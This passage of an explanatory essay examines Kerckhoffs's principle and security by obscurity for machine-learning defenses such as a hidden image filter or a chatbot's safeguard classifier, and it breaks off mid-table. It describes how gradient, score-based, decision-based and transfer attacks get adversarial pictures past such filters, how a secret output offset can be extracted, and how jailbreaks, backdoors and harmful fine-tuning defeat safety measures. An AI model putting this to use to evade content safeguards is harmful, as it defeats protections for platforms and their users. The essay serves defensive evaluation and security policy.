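# Obscurity, restricted access and Kerckhoffs's principle for machine learning defenses

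## Kerckhoffs's principle and the levels of access to a model

Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule from cryptography that engineers now apply to computer security in general. It holds that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except a small key. Security by obscurity is the opposite practice of relying on the attacker not knowing how the system works. Most security engineers distrust it, but many companies that run machine learning systems keep their models hidden, limit how often anyone may query them, and count both measures as protection. According to *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, a game-theoretic paper from October 2026, security researchers have argued against obscurity for decades, while AI companies have more recently adopted arguments for it to justify keeping their models secret.

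### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, and in machine learning it learns to do this from examples. Training produces the weights, a long list of numbers that determine what the model computes. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights.

An image-sharing service might run a filter for violent pictures. Users upload pictures through an API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. The filter gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the service blocks everything that scores above 0.5. The company has not published the filter's architecture or weights. Companies that offer chatbots often run a similar filter called a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs for prohibited content.

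An attacker who wants to get a violent picture past the filter can alter it slightly, so that people see the same picture but the filter misclassifies it. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, gives the usual formal definition. Let $x$ be a natural input, $D$ a measure of distance between inputs and $\epsilon$ a small number. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. For pictures, $D$ is often the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values range from 0 to 255 and $\epsilon = 8$, the attacker may raise or lower each value by at most 8.

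Requiring an altered input to stay close to the original is a convenient way to ensure that the right answer hasn't changed, but it fits some tasks badly. Carlini and colleagues point out that someone disguising a malicious program can change as much of the code as they like, provided that the program still does its damage. Similarly, a user can completely reword a prohibited request to a chatbot and still be asking for the same thing.

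From the definition one gets a measure of how robust a model $f$ is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The formula takes the highest loss that any permitted alteration of each input can produce, then averages over inputs. It does not include what the attacker knows. The maximum depends on the weights, which are the same whether or not anyone outside the company has seen them. So hiding the filter removes no adversarial examples. It can make them harder to find, and the dispute is about how much harder and for how long.

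### From field ciphers to open design

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, an article the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published in January 1883. It lists six requirements for a cipher that army commanders could use among themselves for an unlimited time. Several reflect their period: the cipher must suit the telegraph, one person must be able to carry and operate it, and using it must not strain the mind. The second requirement, which lasted as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into the enemy's hands without trouble.

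When Kerckhoffs wrote about secrecy, he meant keeping the material part of the system secret: the tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices. He did not mean the key, which his third requirement says the correspondents must be able to memorise and change at will. Too many people had to carry the tables, dictionaries and devices. He wrote that, even without suspecting any clerk of taking bribes, one could see that every engagement in which one of the holders took part could compromise the whole system. He also cited a case from the Napoleonic wars, in which a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

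Kerckhoffs applied the requirement even to a cipher that seemed strong. An Austrian colonel named Fleissner had improved the grille, a plate with holes cut in it through which the sender writes the letters of a message in scrambled order. Kerckhoffs thought the improved version looked undecipherable, but he rejected it for use in war because it depended on secrecy.

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that a cipher only had to delay the enemy. Orders in the field soon go out of date, they said, so a cipher that takes three or four hours to break is good enough, and one can always change the key. Kerckhoffs answered that many messages matter for longer than a day, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that once the enemy has broken one message, he can immediately read every later message under the same key. He agreed that a system must allow key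 changes but warned against relying on them amid the accidents of a long campaign. People make nearly the same argument about delay when they defend hiding a model on the ground that this slows attackers down.

Sixty-six years later, the American mathematician Claude Shannon made this requirement an assumption of his mathematics in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*: "the enemy knows the system being used". By "system" he meant a family of transformations from messages to ciphertexts, together with the probability of each key. The enemy does not know which key was chosen. A system with only one possible key therefore has no secrecy, since anyone who knows the system can decrypt its messages.

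Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know which system they face, and he gave two answers. First, his definition already covers much of that ignorance. A codebreaker who can't tell whether a message went through a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher can treat the choice among them as part of the key. Counted this way, keeping the design secret may add little. Three candidate designs at most triple the number of keys to consider, whereas a simple substitution alphabet alone has 26!, or about 4 × 10^26, keys. Second, even if a design is so new that the enemy could not have listed it among the candidates, assuming that the enemy knows it is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because one must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

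In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave computer security its own version of Kerckhoffs's principle. One of its eight design principles, open design, states that the design should not be secret and that protection should rest on keys or passwords, which are easier to keep secret than the design. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduced the page in slides for a computer security course. Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons for open design: many reviewers can examine an open mechanism without weakening it, a sceptical user can check that the system is good enough for his purpose, and it is unrealistic to maintain secrecy about any widely distributed system.

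That last reason does not carry over easily to the image filter, because the company keeps the weights on its own servers, receives pictures and returns only answers. Anyone who wants to apply open design to hosted models has to rely on the two reasons about review, or else show that the answers reveal the model.

### Keeping a secret and depending on it

Kerckhoffs's second requirement is that a system must remain secure even if the enemy captures it. This is weaker than requiring publication, since a general whose cipher meets the requirement may still keep the manual secret. People often quote the principle as if it did require publication. In *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, for example, Bruce Schneier (2002) credited Kerckhoffs with the basic rule of cryptography to use published, public algorithms. Steve Bellovin, a security researcher quoted in the wiki article *Kerckhoffs' Principle*,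 took the weaker reading, commenting that Kerckhoffs said neither to publish everything nor to keep everything secret.

Schneier's reading does have some support in Kerckhoffs's text. About a page after the six requirements, Kerckhoffs advised the war ministry to give up secret methods altogether and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, that pupils could pass on to anyone, and that neighbouring countries could copy. He leaned towards openness himself, but he offered this as advice to an administration, and the principle named after him requires only that disclosure do no harm.

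The difference matters because hiding a design can help. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which argues for transparency in AI, concedes that if an operator uses the best available protections and also doesn't explain them, attackers may have a harder time because they must first work out what they are facing. The paper objects to obscurity as the main protection, which it considers risky at best and at worst a source of false security. Saltzer and Schroeder recorded a similar division in a footnote. They wrote that nearly everyone accepted that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance, but that some people, especially those used to military security, would still keep the design secret to make breaking in harder and, above all, to increase the risk of getting caught.

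Whether secrecy does more harm than good is still disputed. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* classes the usual reasons against obscurity as claims about economics and human behaviour, not computer science. One such reason is that attackers may learn of a flaw in a closed system long before most defenders do. Such claims may hold for some systems and not others, so citing Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle cannot settle the case of the image filter.

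### Threat models and adaptive attacks

Calling a filter secure means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model describes the goal, knowledge and abilities of the attacker that a defense is claimed to withstand. For the image filter, the attacker might want to get a violent picture accepted but have no interest in getting harmless pictures blocked. He can change each pixel value by at most 8 and send 1,000 pictures a day, and he knows the architecture but not the weights. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

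Carlini and colleagues also want the statement for a scientific reason, since without it no experiment could refute the claim. An attack must also stay within the stated limits to count as a refutation. Someone who defeats the filter by changing pixels by 20 has learned something useful but has not broken a defense claimed to work for changes of up to 8. Similarly, an attack that uses a model's weights does not refute a company's promise of security only against people without them. That promise still may not describe the attackers the company will actually meet.

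An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces, while an off-the-shelf attack is built for other defenses and run unchanged. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), from a neighbouring field, measures the gap between them. The attack uses image-recognition models to infer what a chip is processing from the electricity it draws. The defense distorts the images these models receive, using a fixed and public rule. Against an attacker who ignored the defense, the strongest setting held one of the models to 45.5% accuracy. The model reached 56.5% when the attacker applied the same distortion to the training images and retrained it. The researchers cited Kerckhoffs's principle as their reason for running the second test. They called their defense obfuscation and, after seeing the result, claimed no security against an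 adaptive attacker.

### Four levels of access to the filter

With white-box access, the attacker has the weights, the architecture and the defense. He can run the filter on his own machine as often as he likes without the company seeing it. More important, he can compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value at once whether increasing it would raise or lower the violence score. He shifts each value slightly in the direction that helps him, recomputes the gradient, and repeats.

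Everything below that is black-box access, in which the attacker sees at most the model's answers to chosen inputs. Suppose that the API returns the score. The attacker uploads his picture and reads 0.83; he alters a patch of sky and reads 0.81. He has learned that the alteration helped, and he keeps it. An attack that works from such numbers is a score-based attack. It can approximate the gradient, though at a price. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 values, so testing them one at a time takes over 150,000 uploads for what the owner of the weights gets from a single calculation. (Practical attacks are thriftier than this.)

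If the API instead returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the attacker can't see the drop from 0.83 to 0.81, because both pictures come back as blocked. A decision-based attack, which uses only the final label, has to find where the label flips and search along that boundary.

At the lowest level of access, the attacker gets no answer from the model. For example, the service might pass the filter's verdict to its moderators and tell the uploader nothing. His only option is then a transfer attack, in which he trains or downloads a substitute, called a surrogate model, computes an adversarial example on it, and hopes that the example also fools the hidden filter. It is difficult for an operator to keep attackers at this level. If the site removes violent pictures within the hour, the uploader can learn the filter's label by waiting to see whether his picture stays up.

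Real cases fall between these levels. In a talk, Vassilev, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, placed a gray-box level between white-box and black-box. Carlini and colleagues mention attackers who have the training data or can make a limited number of queries. What an attacker knows about the design and what answers he receives can also vary separately, so the levels don't form a single scale from full knowledge to none. He may have read a full description of the filter and its defense and still receive only labels. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to assume that the defense algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker lacks the weights.

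They limit their own guide to white-box tests, reasoning that a defense that survives those will also survive attackers with less access. The converse does not hold, because an attacker who has the weights may need only seconds to break a filter that resists every label-only attack.

### What "hidden" can mean

A company that calls its filter hidden may mean that it hasn't disclosed the design, that it hasn't disclosed the weights, or that it limits who can query the filter and how often. Kerckhoffs's principle applies differently to each of these.

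Keeping a model's design secret is obscurity in the ordinary sense. The architecture, the training method and the workings of any defense correspond to the tables and devices that Kerckhoffs wanted an army to be able to lose to the enemy without making its cipher insecure.

Weights are harder to classify. They look like a key because they are numbers plugged into a design that may be public. But Carlini and colleagues would accept as a secret only something that the defender can easily replace and that queries cannot extract. Weights are expensive to replace, and every answer the filter gives depends on them, so queries may reveal something about them. In size and permanence they resemble the army's code dictionary, but the company can keep them on its own servers, whereas officers carried the dictionary with them.

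Limits on querying are a form of access control, not obscurity. Saltzer and Schroeder define authorizing as granting someone access to certain information, and authenticating as verifying that a person making a request is who he claims to be. A company can announce that each verified customer may send 1,000 pictures a day without weakening the limit, which passes Kerckhoffs's test as long as it holds against people who know about it. The same is true of a public decision to return labels instead of scores.

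Query limits of this kind fall under another of the 1975 principles, complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Identifying the source is the weak point of a query limit. An attacker with 500 accounts can submit 500,000 pictures a day, and if the company's only safeguard against that is a secret method for spotting linked accounts, the defense again depends on obscurity.

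Carlini and colleagues hold the strictest of the three main positions, that a defense deserves trust only if it withstands an attacker who knows how it works. Supporters of hidden models reply that most real attackers have neither the weights nor unlimited queries, and that security against those attackers is worth having. Others take a middle position and would publish the design but rely for protection on a small secret that the operator can change.

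## The case for assuming the attacker knows the defense

A company that calls the image filter robust to changes of 8 per pixel value is claiming that no attack within that limit gets a violent picture past it. Carlini and colleagues call this a negative goal. No number of failed attacks can prove the claim, because a single successful one would refute it. The best evidence a company can have is that capable people who knew how the filter works tried hard to break it and failed.

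Testing on random inputs is no substitute for testing against an attacker who deliberately looks for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tries have less than a 0.1% chance of distinguishing it from a system that never fails. An attacker nearly always finds a failure in an ordinary classifier. *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* describes a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, which in late 2020 included an ordinary model for comparison. That model correctly classified 94.78% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy fell to 0.00% when the testers could change each pixel value by up to 8.

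### Why full knowledge is the level to test

White-box tests cover weaker attackers because someone who has the weights can run the filter on his own machine and look only at the labels. If $A_{\text{label}}$ is the set of attacks that need only labels and $A_{\text{white}}$ is the set open to someone with the weights, then

$$A_{\text{label}} \subseteq A_{\text{white}}$$

and a filter that withstands every attack in the larger set also withstands every attack in the smaller one. The larger set also contains gradient attacks, so the reverse doesn't follow.

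This argument applies to attackers, not to particular attack programs. A program that follows the gradient can fail on a model that a cruder program beats. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress a picture before classifying it, a defense named Hyperprior kept 78.84% accuracy against the white-box version of a standard attack but only 48.76% against the black-box version. Its accuracy fell to 0.98% when the researchers replaced its misleading gradients with an approximation. A tester who ran only the white-box program would have called the defense a success. Because of failures like this, Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks and want the tester to show that every attack that might defeat the defense fails.

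They also see no justification for testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner used such an attacker in a 2017 paper, but only to show that some defenses failed even against him. According to the guide, they regret not making this explicit and ask others to stop citing the paper to justify such tests.

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, applied each of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles to learned models and came to a similar view. Under the principle of open design, he argued that hiding a model rarely makes adversarial examples much harder to find. An insider may leak the model, or someone who owns a device that runs it may reverse-engineer the software. Even if neither happens, an attacker who can query the model can train a surrogate on its answers. Papernot wrote that transfer attacks tend to work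 because different models make many of the same mistakes. These are empirical claims, and they may be false of a particular model. For instance, an attacker can't reverse-engineer a filter from a device if the filter runs only on the company's servers.

Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to compare the work factor, meaning the resources needed to get around a mechanism, with the resources of a likely attacker. Papernot also observed that the attacker's work factor is generally much lower when the defender commits to an approach first, a point that does not depend on leaks. A company that deploys a filter is committed to it until the next change, so an attacker can study how the filter behaves before choosing a method. A tester who chooses attacks before seeing the defense therefore gets this order wrong.

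This position still allows narrower claims. Carlini and colleagues accept that a paper on protecting one spam detector from people who can't access the model needs a very different evaluation from a paper on the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car's vision. They object to claims that hold only while the defense algorithm stays secret.

### Two tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues require that a secret be easy for the defender to replace and that queries reveal nothing about it.

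Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector (a list of numbers) that the defender adds to the model's output. Suppose that the image filter scores pictures for three classes, violent, suggestive and harmless, and that for some picture $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = (0.70,\ 0.20,\ 0.10)$$

The company adds the secret $r = (0.05,\ -0.12,\ 0.07)$ to every answer, so the uploader sees $(0.75,\ 0.08,\ 0.17)$. An attacker who knows what the model should have returned needs one subtraction:

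$$(0.75,\ 0.08,\ 0.17) - (0.70,\ 0.20,\ 0.10) = (0.05,\ -0.12,\ 0.07)$$

He now has $r$ and can remove it from every later answer. When the model returns $(0.25,\ 0.48,\ 0.27)$ for his next picture, he knows the true scores are $(0.20,\ 0.60,\ 0.20)$.

If the attacker has the weights, he can compute the expected output himself. If he doesn't, he can upload a picture so plainly harmless that the model will almost certainly return something close to $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$, which gives him a good estimate of $r$. Often he needn't bother. A score-based attack needs only the change from one answer to the next, and there the secret cancels:

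$$\big(f(x') + r\big) - \big(f(x) + r\big) = f(x') - f(x)$$

This vector passes the replacement test because the company can draw a new one instantly. But replacing it is pointless, because it fails the extraction test so badly that one more query with a known answer would reveal the new vector too. If the company drew a fresh vector for every query, the subtraction would reveal only a vector that the company won't use again. Carlini and colleagues count such fresh randomness as a legitimate secret, provided that the attacker is allowed to know its distribution.

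### Weights as a secret

To replace leaked weights, the company has to train the model again. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of how much computation this takes for a small robust classifier. The paper used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training pictures and trains the model on the altered versions. Its best CIFAR-10 model needed 300 million synthetic pictures and more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. At the chip speed implied by another estimate in the paper, that is about a month of work for one high-end graphics processor. A company can afford this, though a large language model costs far more to train. By comparison, a computer can generate a new cipher key in well under a second.

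The new weights may restore little of the company's protection, which is a bigger problem than their cost. After an army changes its key, the enemy can't use the stolen one to read new messages. But if Papernot is right that different models share many of their errors, a filter retrained on the same pictures will probably accept many of the adversarial examples that the attacker computed with the stolen filter.

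The extraction test needs some care, because a cipher's output depends on its key just as a classifier's answers depend on its weights. Cryptographers design a cipher so that its output reveals nothing useful about the key, but a classifier's answers have to be informative because people query it to learn how it classifies their pictures. The attacker also doesn't need the exact weights, since a copy that makes similar mistakes is enough for computing adversarial examples.

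So weights fail both tests as Carlini and colleagues state them. But the extraction test rules out any leakage, so it treats a model that an attacker can copy with a thousand queries the same as one that takes a billion. A company might reasonably care about that difference. The tests identify secrets that can support a security claim, but they don't measure how long a secret that fails them will delay an attacker.

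### Testers who lack access

Secrecy can also mislead the defender. Someone who has spent months on a defense wants it to work and is inclined to believe it does when the first attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool." Sometimes the usual attacks fail only because the defense hides its gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes one such image defense, whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 62% to 11% under attacks adapted to it.

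Restricting testers' access to the model creates the same uncertainty. A tester who has only API access and fails to break the image filter can't tell whether the filter is strong or whether he failed because he couldn't compute the gradient.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about audits, which are structured evaluations meant to find an AI system's risks. An auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs has to guess which inputs matter, because there are far too many to try. Such audits are unreliable at finding failures that ordinary test sets miss, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a chatbot's restrictions, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. Some of the best attacks on language models use gradients to assemble strings that look like gibberish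 to people. A human tester or a search without gradients would be very unlikely to find one.

A black-box auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the refusal might come from the language model or from a safeguard classifier in front of it, and the auditor can't find out how the model would behave if somebody got past the classifier. The auditor can't retrain the model either. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures, and an attacker could try the same if the weights leaked. A developer who knows what the auditor will ask can also adjust the answers while leaving the flaw in place.

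In Casper and colleagues' clearest example, an auditor has a negative goal, which is to establish that a chatbot does not tailor its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, he can collect conversations in which it didn't, but these are weak evidence about the conversations he hasn't tried. With access to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), he can test whether they differ between users who have said they are conservative and those who have said they are liberal. If no classifier can use the activations to tell the two groups apart, the model has little basis for treating them differently. Casper and colleagues admit that the tools for inspecting activations are still imperfect. Their paper also surveys earlier research rather than running both kinds of audit on the same systems, so it gives no figure for how many more flaws auditors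 with full access would find.

Black-box audits also have some advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results describe how the system will behave in practice. The same method works on models of any internal design. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more access.

None of this requires a company to publish its weights. Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors fuller access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An auditor could run white-box tests through an API that prevents copying, or work at the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. A company can hide its filter from attackers and still have it tested by people who know everything about it. The self-deception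 argument applies to a company that also hides the filter from its testers, or that takes the public's failure to break it as evidence that it is strong.

### Does openness help the attacker as much?

If access to a design helps testers find flaws, it should help attackers find them too. Anderson (2002), in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, asked which side gains more and concluded that, under certain assumptions, they gain equally. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, adapted a model from the study of software reliability. Let $E_i$ be the rate at which random tests run into bug $i$. After $t$ tests, the probability that nobody has found the bug is $e^{-E_i t}$. In a large program whose owners remove bugs as they find them, the rate $E$ at which the remaining bugs cause failures settles at roughly

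$$E \approx \frac{K}{t}$$

where $K$ depends on how good the code was to begin with. Twice as much testing halves the failure rate. As a rule of thumb, a program that should run for 10,000 hours between failures needs 10,000 hours of testing.

Now suppose that the vendor withholds the source code, which makes every bug $\lambda$ times harder to find. An attacker without the code finds bugs at $1/\lambda$ of the earlier rate. But if the testers also worked without the code, their $t$ hours achieved only as much as $t/\lambda$ hours would have with it, and they left more bugs behind. Putting both effects together gives

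$$E \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{K}{t/\lambda} = \frac{K}{t}$$

and $\lambda$ drops out. With $\lambda = 5$ and 10,000 hours of testing, the closed program has had the equivalent of 2,000 hours. An attacker with the code would break it in about 2,000 hours. An attacker without the code needs five times as long, or 10,000 hours, exactly what the open program would have cost him.

In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, Anderson (2005) listed the assumptions behind the equivalence: there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, the bugs are independent and identically distributed, people discover them at random, and the vendor fixes each bug at once. He denied having shown that open and closed systems are always equally secure. Real systems violate these assumptions, and he wanted people to argue about which violations matter in a given case.

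The formula can also be used to argue for secrecy. If the testers have the code and the attackers don't, only the attackers are handicapped, and the failure rate drops to $K/\lambda t$. In the example above, the attacker would need 50,000 hours. Anderson expected this advantage to fade in commercial software, because tens of thousands of outside testers without the code soon do far more work than a few dozen insiders with it. The owner of a hosted image filter doesn't have to rely on outside testers and can keep paying insiders to attack it with full access. So Anderson's model can justify hiding the filter, but only if the owner tests it as an informed attacker would.

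Other breaches of the assumptions count against secrecy. Banks used a relatively obscure design of cryptographic processor to protect cash machine PINs for about two decades. Researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and Anderson judged that the technology had become largely ineffective. The long period without published attacks mostly reflected how few outsiders were looking. In other cases, neither openness nor secrecy helps the defender much. If a program has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average, an attacker will find one of them in about 1,000 hours. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, so the chance that he has fixed the one the attacker finds is roughly 0.1%.

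Classifiers resemble this last program more than they resemble Anderson's ideal one. A programmer can usually fix a bug for good, but nobody can patch a single adversarial example that way. Casper and colleagues note that training on the examples an audit turns up can leave the underlying problem in place. The attack that reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 model to 0.00% accuracy succeeded on every test picture the model would otherwise have classified correctly, so testers could not have exhausted the model's flaws. We therefore can't use Anderson's equality to determine whether openness helps or hurts the image filter.

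### The comparison with ciphers

In cryptography, designers can meet Kerckhoffs's standard. The widely used cipher AES has at least $2^{128}$ possible keys. Its design has been public for more than twenty years, and in that time nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher. Papernot acknowledged that machine learning does not yet have provable guarantees on the level of cryptography's.

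Even the best defended classifiers are often wrong under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models. The most robust of them on CIFAR-10 classifies 75.28% of pictures correctly when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8. The roughly one in four that it gets wrong include the 6.4% it misclassifies without an attack. The best ordinary model misclassifies only 0.5% of unaltered pictures, so if an operator switched to the robust model, it would make nearly thirteen times as many mistakes on honest users' uploads. Part of that difference comes from comparing different architectures. On unaltered pictures, the defended models in this category are on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary model and 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same or a similar architecture.

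Even 75.28% may be too high. The figure comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which took the previous record holder, at 73.71%, and added a step that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. The step has a gradient of zero for those values, which can stop a gradient attack without removing any adversarial examples. One of the four attacks in RobustBench's standard test works without gradients, which offers some protection against a misleading result. But the four attacks are fixed rather than adapted to the defense, so 75.28% is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. On ImageNet, a set of larger and more varied photographs, *MeanSparse* reported 62.12% with changes of only up to 4.

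The best CIFAR-10 figure on the leaderboard was 65.87% in late 2020, and the record has risen by less than ten points since. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%, however large the models and datasets became. In their small study, people also scored about 90% on the altered pictures, because around a tenth of the pictures no longer matched their original labels. A fair target is therefore nearer 90% than 100%. They estimated that reaching 90% with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips.

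The principle is still a sound test of security claims despite these results. A company with no robust classifier still has to expect that someone will learn how its filter works, just as a general with no good cipher has to expect that the enemy will capture his manual. The results show that none of these models is secure against an informed attacker at this limit.

They do make the principle less useful as advice. Kerckhoffs could reject Fleissner's grille and ask for a better system, but a site that has to filter pictures today must choose among models that all fail his test. Its operators need to know how much harder each measure makes an attack. Papernot allowed for this. Citing the computer scientist Butler Lampson, he wrote that no real system is perfectly secure and that practical security means making a successful attack harder, in balance with the cost of recovering from one. He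 granted that hiding gradients makes more work for the attacker, although an adaptive attacker can get around it. He also suggested having the model withhold its answer whenever its confidence is low, a measure that does not have to be secret. An attacker who knows the threshold can probably adapt to it, but will have to work harder.

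## The case that hidden models and limited queries protect

An operator who can't get a robust filter can still make it expensive to attack the one he has, and supporters of hidden models build their case on that expense. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, assume that attackers and defenders both weigh costs against benefits, so that an attack happens only when it pays. Let $B$ be what an attacker gains from getting a violent picture past the image filter, and $C$ what the attempt costs him in time, money and risk. He attacks if

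$$B > C$$

Hiding the filter raises $C$ and leaves $B$ unchanged. An attacker with the weights can prepare his picture in seconds, out of the company's sight. Without them, he may have to upload hundreds of versions of the same violent picture from an account that the company can close at any time. A vandal willing to spend ten minutes on the prank gives up, but a propagandist with a budget probably keeps trying.

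A post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, likewise argues that obscurity and secrecy give systems in general some security because they increase the work an opponent must do. Its writer accepted some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity", starting with talks in 1990.

Keeping a model's weights secret also makes no difference to honest users, whereas switching to a robust model means more mistakes on their uploads. Supporters of secrecy can accept that hiding a filter removes none of its adversarial examples, because they claim only that fewer people will find it worthwhile to look for one.

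### When secrecy helps a defender

Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University and formerly the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, tried to work out when this kind of secrecy helps. Writing to Full Disclosure, a security mailing list, he framed his question as how far Kerckhoffs's assumption generalises beyond cryptography. His 2004 article, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, starts from two effects of disclosing a design. Disclosure may tip attackers off to a weakness they would have missed, and it may help defenders to fix it. Combining the two gives four cases:

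| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |

Swire thought that secrecy suits the military because an army knows who its defenders are and can order them to fix a weakness. Disclosure does more good where many third parties run the same software and nobody can warn only the friendly ones or make them install a fix. By this measure, the image filter is closer to a military base than to packaged software. One company runs it, and when the company improves it, every user gets the improved version at once. Telling outsiders how it works helps the defense only if they find flaws that the company's own testers missed. (*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* treats the same choice as a game between attacker and defender.)

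A secret defense also loses its value as people run into it. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, an earlier draft on the same theme, used the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but anyone who gets past it knows where it is and can tell others. Swire concluded that secrecy works best when attackers get only one attempt, learn little from it and don't share what they learn.

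A filter that is open to the public is vulnerable to repeated attempts. Swire gave the firewall, which screens messages entering a company's network, as one example of a defense that must survive repeated attack. A hacker anywhere in the world can send it thousands of probes with almost no effort. A user who may upload 1,000 pictures a day can probe a filter in much the same way.

How much the attacker learns depends on what the company returns. Swire contrasted the pit with a hidden camera, which an intruder can pass many times without discovering it. A filter that returns a score resembles the pit, since the attacker can see from each score whether his last change helped. A filter that sends its result only to moderators is more like the camera, although the attacker may still learn the result by checking whether his picture is still up.

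The company has little control over whether attackers share what they find. Swire mentioned video-game players, who post secrets and cheats almost as soon as a game comes out. Someone who finds an altered picture that passes the filter can post the file in the same way. Every user faces the same filter, so the picture will pass for all of them until the company blocks it.

Swire reduced these conditions to one, which is how closely an attack resembles a first attempt. For a hosted filter, limiting queries probably matters more than keeping the weights secret, because an attacker with unlimited attempts can eventually find where the filter fails without seeing the weights. Swire also suggested that a defender could change the defense between attacks, by filling in old pits and digging new ones. Retraining the filter would be a poor way to change it if, as Papernot's argument suggests, the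 new version keeps many of the old one's errors.

In *Re: Security & Obscurity*, a mailing-list reply to Swire, Dave Aitel (2004) of the security firm Immunity objected that the comparison with physical attacks misses how people break software. He normally has the whole program on his own machine, where he can run and rewind it as often as he likes. Swire had pointed out that an attacker may lack continuous access to a program on someone else's system. Aitel acknowledged that this is true of web applications, but called them one of very few classes of attack in which the researcher has no copy. A model offered only through an API belongs to this class, so his objection doesn't apply to it unless the weights leak or the attacker can build a good substitute.

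Aitel also complained that Swire never defined "effective", which to Aitel meant return on investment. Swire ranked his variables only as high or low. In the blog post *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends, 2004), Adam Shostack doubted that defenders can easily estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. He warned that a defender who guesses too low will tell himself that an attack will take weeks. Swire agreed in a comment that this is often hard to estimate. The filter's owner can use Swire's conditions to see which changes would make secrecy more useful, but not to predict how long an attack would then take.

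### How much access outsiders have

Between 21 April and 6 July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry, 51.7% of whom had models in production. They asked whether a third party could access the training data, the model, its inputs or its outputs, and compared the answers with the access that attacks in research papers require.

Of the respondents, 75.5% said that third parties could not access the model, and 7.7% said that it was publicly available. White-box evasion, the use of adversarial examples by someone who has the model, requires both access to the model and a way to submit inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents described a system that allowed both. Grosse and colleagues found that 34.6% described a system open to black-box evasion, which doesn't require having the model. If these answers are accurate, hiding the model already prevents gradient attacks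 on most of the systems that outsiders can query.

Grosse and colleagues also asked survey respondents how many queries a third party could submit. For comparison, they took the query budgets of 11 black-box evasion papers and 40 model extraction papers from earlier literature reviews.

| Queries open to third parties | Share of respondents | Evasion papers needing this many | Extraction papers needing this many |
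|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
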